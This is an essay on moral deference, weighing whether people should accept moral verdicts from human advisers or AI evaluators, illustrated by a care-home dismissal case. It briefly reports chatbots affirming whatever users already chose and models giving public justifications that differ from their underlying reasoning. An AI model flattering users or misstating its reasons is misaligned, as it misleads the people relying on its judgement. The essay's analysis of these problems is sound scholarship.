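Someone who follows moral advice may accept that an act is right without seeing why. Philosophers call this moral deference, and many find it troubling, although few object to deferring to a doctor about a rash. Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, imagines a woman, Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has realised that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills holds that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so, and that "refusing to do so is unacceptable".

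*Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* explains that one of these reasons concerns the moral worth of our actions. If the manager tells the resident the truth only because someone told her to, she does the right thing, but not because he is entitled to the truth. A later survey, *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013), also discusses the possibility that trusting other people's moral views damages one's character.

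Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, replies that people rely on others' moral judgement all the time without anyone objecting. A journalist leaving for a conflict zone wonders whether it would be lying to evade her family's questions about the trip. A schoolgirl can't tell whether her friends are teasing a new girl or bullying her. Both ask someone whose judgement they trust, and they have good reasons to. The schoolgirl knows she tends to make excuses for her friends. Some people are also better than others at recognising unfairness or cruelty, just as an experienced doctor is better at reading X-rays.

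Sliwa concludes that taking advice in such cases is often just accepting moral testimony, so there can't be a general problem with it. The disturbing examples have other explanations. When a man sees a drowning child and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save her, we are disturbed that he needs to ask.

In *Moral Deference*, Enoch goes further and argues that we have a duty to minimise the risk of acting wrongly, which sometimes requires us to defer to a moral expert. Suppose the manager would handle 20 in 100 difficult cases badly on her own, but only 5 if she followed a good adviser. If she insisted on her own judgement, she would exercise her moral understanding but handle 15 more residents' cases badly.

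Part of Hills's view survives this argument. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that deferring might almost always be the right thing to do and still be second best, because reaching the same knowledge without deferring would have been better. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) similarly grants that relying on testimony is often less than ideal but denies that this makes it bad. That seems right. A manager who has to answer the resident this afternoon should take good advice now and work out the reasons later.

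### When the adviser is an AI

Hills's objection applies equally to human advisers. If the manager accepts "tell him the truth" without grasping why, she understands no more if the advice came from a bishop instead of a chatbot. An AI evaluator is a better adviser in one respect, because it will explain its verdict at any hour and answer as many follow-up questions as she likes, so she has less excuse for accepting the verdict blindly.

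In other respects, deferring to an AI is riskier. The schoolgirl asks someone who doesn't share her bias towards her friends. But the Stanford study found that chatbots often affirm whatever the user has already chosen, so the manager might hear her own bias repeated and take it for independent advice. She may also know far less about an AI evaluator's record than about that of a colleague whose decisions she has watched for ten years, and if Sparrow is right, nobody stands behind the AI's words.

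It also matters whether many people rely on the same judge. Suppose 1,000 care homes face the same question and each asks a different nurse, who has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. About 50 homes would get bad advice, and people would notice that those homes were acting differently from the rest. Now suppose all 1,000 homes ask one evaluator, which also has a 5% chance of being wrong and gives everyone the same answer. There would be a 5% chance that every home got bad advice. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but a shared mistake is harder to detect because no home would stand out.

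### A decision that nobody made

If the owner lets the evaluator decide whether to dismiss the manager, she is no longer free to disregard its verdict. In the doctoral thesis, Semler considers a similar case, in which an executive has to fire one of two employees and can delegate the choice to her assistant or to an AI system. Semler supposes that the assistant and the AI system would both choose the right person and give the right reasons, but argues that it still matters which of them the executive delegates to.

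The difference is that the assistant is a moral agent. If he fires someone unjustly, he wrongs her, and she can demand an apology, compensation or an acknowledgement of what he did. In Semler's view, current AI systems can harm people but cannot wrong them, any more than the wind can. An employee has a right to a fair decision, and a system that cannot violate this right cannot respect it either.

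A natural reply is that the executive has wronged the employee by delegating the decision. Semler answers that this misidentifies the wrong, because the employee's complaint is that someone fired her unjustly, not that someone sent her case to an algorithm. But the executive can still be the one who fired her unjustly. If the care home's owner dismisses the manager because of a score, he has dismissed her, just as if he had tossed a coin, and she can complain to him about the dismissal itself.

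She lost the chance to be heard, because nobody considered her side before the owner acted. He could give her that chance by reading her account and making up his own mind, using the evaluator only as a source of evidence. Semler also allows delegation when the stakes are low, and says that the people affected can waive their claim to a decision by a moral agent. An employee who distrusts her boss might well prefer to have the evaluator decide.

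### A moral agent that feels nothing

That argument is about systems that are not moral agents. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, imagines future ones that are. They recognise moral reasons and act on them, but they are not phenomenally conscious. We might expect to have no reason to prefer an equally competent human for any moral decision, a view that Semler calls Indifference. Semler rejects it. With the details that the thesis supplies, the argument is roughly this:

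1. A moral agent without consciousness has no interests or rights of its own and feels no emotions.
2. It therefore cannot have an equal relationship with a person, return a person's feelings, or feel guilt when it does wrong.
3. Some moral decisions call for someone who can do these things.
4. So for those decisions we have reason to prefer a human, even if the machine would decide equally well.

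Whether it matters who judges depends on the decision. When a mechanic decides whether a customer with a sick cat at home may jump the queue, the customer needs her request weighed fairly, and a machine that is a moral agent could do that. But when a military commander sends a soldier on a mission that may kill her, Semler thinks that soldiers and their commander should share a sense of being in it together, and that the commander should feel the weight of the decision and have to live with it. Medicine falls in between, since a patient may not care who does a one-off screening but may want a doctor who feels for her during years of treatment.

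Semler acknowledges that the first premise is an assumption. Some philosophers think that a being without consciousness could have moral status, and if they are right, people might owe something to the machine. But it would have no feelings, so part of the argument would still hold.

Jurors are a harder case for the third premise. Semler says that people should never be indifferent between human and artificial jurors, because a juror must be able to relate to the defendant as an equal member of the moral community. But courts exclude jurors who know the defendant, and a juror who feels nothing about the case can still return a valid verdict. A better argument, which Semler takes from the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, is that jurors should be people who could themselves be tried under the same law. This argument is about political equality, and it would exclude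 an artificial juror whether or not the juror had feelings.

Semler also compares humans and machines of equal competence, so we can't infer from the argument how much better a machine would have to be before we should choose it. As with autonomous weapons, a large enough improvement in safety could outweigh the reason to prefer a human.

A care home's decision to dismiss its manager seems closer to the commander's decision than to the mechanic's, at least if she has worked there for years. She might reasonably want the owner to face her in person. But Semler claims only that we have reason to prefer that a human make some decisions, and leaves open whether anyone has a right to this.

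### Reserving decisions for people

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote Eliza, was alarmed when some psychiatrists saw the program as the beginnings of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished what computers can decide from what they ought to decide. He recalled that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum objected that even if a computer could reach a judge's verdicts, that would not show that it should do so.

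Weizenbaum wrote that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody knew how to make computers wise. As the word "now" implies, this argument would no longer apply if someone built a wise machine. He also objected to replacing people in roles that involve respect, understanding and love, and that objection would still apply to better machines. This second objection resembles Semler's argument, though Weizenbaum applied it more widely.

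European law gives people some protection of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016, gives them a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that other laws authorise or to which the person explicitly consents. When the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give her own point of view and contest the decision.

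The word "solely" could be a large loophole if an owner only had to sign whatever the evaluator recommended. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in 2023 when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score is itself a decision under Article 22 if a lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to give someone a loan.

Pope Leo XIV has taken a similar position. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. Catholic World News reports in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* that he told AI scientists in October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. This warning would apply even if an evaluator were a moral agent, because the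 company that deployed it could use its status as an excuse.

None of these rules guarantees that a person will think about the case. A reviewer who has to approve 400 verdicts in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She may then take the blame for mistakes she had no real chance to catch, a situation the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A rule that reserves a decision for people needs to give them enough time and information to disagree with the machine.

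### Defending a verdict and answering for it

We expect people who make decisions about others to justify those decisions when challenged. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* tests whether AI models can do the same. Nine models gave a verdict and a justification for each of 200 dilemmas that had no clearly preferred answer. Another model then identified the type of argument in each justification and wrote the critical questions for that type. For instance, if an evaluator argued that the lie would harm the resident, the questions might include how likely the harm was and whether the truth would harm him too.

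The models answered the questions, and two judge models graded their defences on whether the claims were believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. The researchers did the same with the reasoning that came before the verdict, where they had access to it or to a summary.

The models' average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 means a defence partly met the criteria. The judges failed a defence on at least one criterion in 18.2% of assessments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed about half the time and accounted for two-thirds of all failures, while GPT-5.4 failed 1% of the time. Almost all failures were for insufficient support. The models rarely contradicted themselves outright (2.1% of assessments), but they often weakened claims under questioning with words such as "might" and "perhaps".

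An evaluator can be right to weaken its claim. Suppose someone asks it whether the resident had ever refused to hear bad news, and it replies that its verdict holds only if he hadn't. The qualified verdict is better than the original, but the scoring could not distinguish it from evasion. The paper acknowledges this and recommends tests in which the people affected by a decision take part and can accept or reject the model's concessions.

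The study also found that the models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justifications they gave to readers. Depending on the model, the justification used a different type of argument from the reasoning in 20% to 42% of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences were about twice as common in the justifications (16%, against 8% in the reasoning). A manager who rebuts the evaluator's justification may therefore fail to address its original reasons. However, the difference in how well the models defended the two texts was small, and may have arisen partly because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts, while a model defending its justification could see only the justification.

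Suppose the manager challenges her dismissal and the evaluator handles every question well. It has defended its verdict without answering for it, as a barrister can defend a judgment she had no part in reaching. A different model could have answered the questions in the study, because the defence required only the dilemma and the text under challenge. To answer for the dismissal, someone must be able to reverse it if the defence fails, make amends, and remain committed in Brandom's sense when the next case comes up. The owner can do all of this, but a typical evaluator can do none of it.

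Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, adds that victims want the wrongdoer to acknowledge the wrong, and that rebooting a server does not do this. We hold companies responsible even though they feel nothing, but Yang points out that the penalties ultimately fall on people. Semler grants that a company that spills oil can pay for the damage, reform its procedures, and perhaps even behave as a guilty person would. Yet people may still want someone to feel bad about the spill.

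A good defence is still valuable, because an owner can't responsibly adopt a verdict unless he can find out how well it stands up to questions. An evaluator that answers those questions clearly makes that easier.

### Losing the habit of judging

Even if each use of an evaluator were harmless, people who relied on evaluators constantly might become worse at judging for themselves. Semler imagines people handing nearly all their moral decisions to accurate AI systems. They would get little practice, and they would have less to do with one another, because working out what we owe someone is one way we relate to them.

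Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* bases a similar worry on Adam Smith's view that we learn to judge our conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. Asking a chatbot for the answer skips this exercise, which the essay compares to sending someone else to the gym. Its author is happy to let AI explain to a four-year-old why the sea is salty. But when the child asks why he can't take a toy from a friend who has two, the author thinks a parent should struggle through an explanation, because both parent and child learn from it.

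Yang is more optimistic and borrows a distinction from the philosophers Cheng-hung Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku. Deferring to an adviser means giving up one's own judgement, while heeding one means listening carefully and still deciding for oneself. A hospital committee that allocates organs could let an AI system compile the medical data and spend the time saved on questions of fairness. If the system's conclusion differed from the committee's, the members would have to examine the system's reasoning. Yang thinks people will mostly heed AI systems rather than defer to them, because people will still have to bear the responsibility that AI systems can't.

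Yang also argues that people should keep the final say because errors accumulate. A system that is right 95% of the time would get five judgements in a row right only 77% of the time, and ten in a row only 60% of the time. But this assumes that the errors are independent and that nobody corrects them along the way. The argument also applies to people, since someone who is right 90% of the time would get ten in a row right only 35% of the time.

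The claim that responsibility keeps people alert is doubtful too. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the system, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. They were responsible for their patients throughout. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the fall, and spotting growths is not moral judgement. But it suggests that being responsible may not be enough to preserve a skill.

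The evaluator's effect on people's own moral judgement probably depends on how they use it. A junior doctor learns to read X-rays by deciding what she sees and then comparing notes with a more experienced colleague. The care-home manager could likewise write down her own verdict and reasons before looking at the evaluator's. Researchers could assign some managers to this routine and have others read the evaluator's answer first, then test both groups on new cases, without help, six months later. Until someone runs that experiment, writing first is a sensible precaution that takes a few minutes per case.
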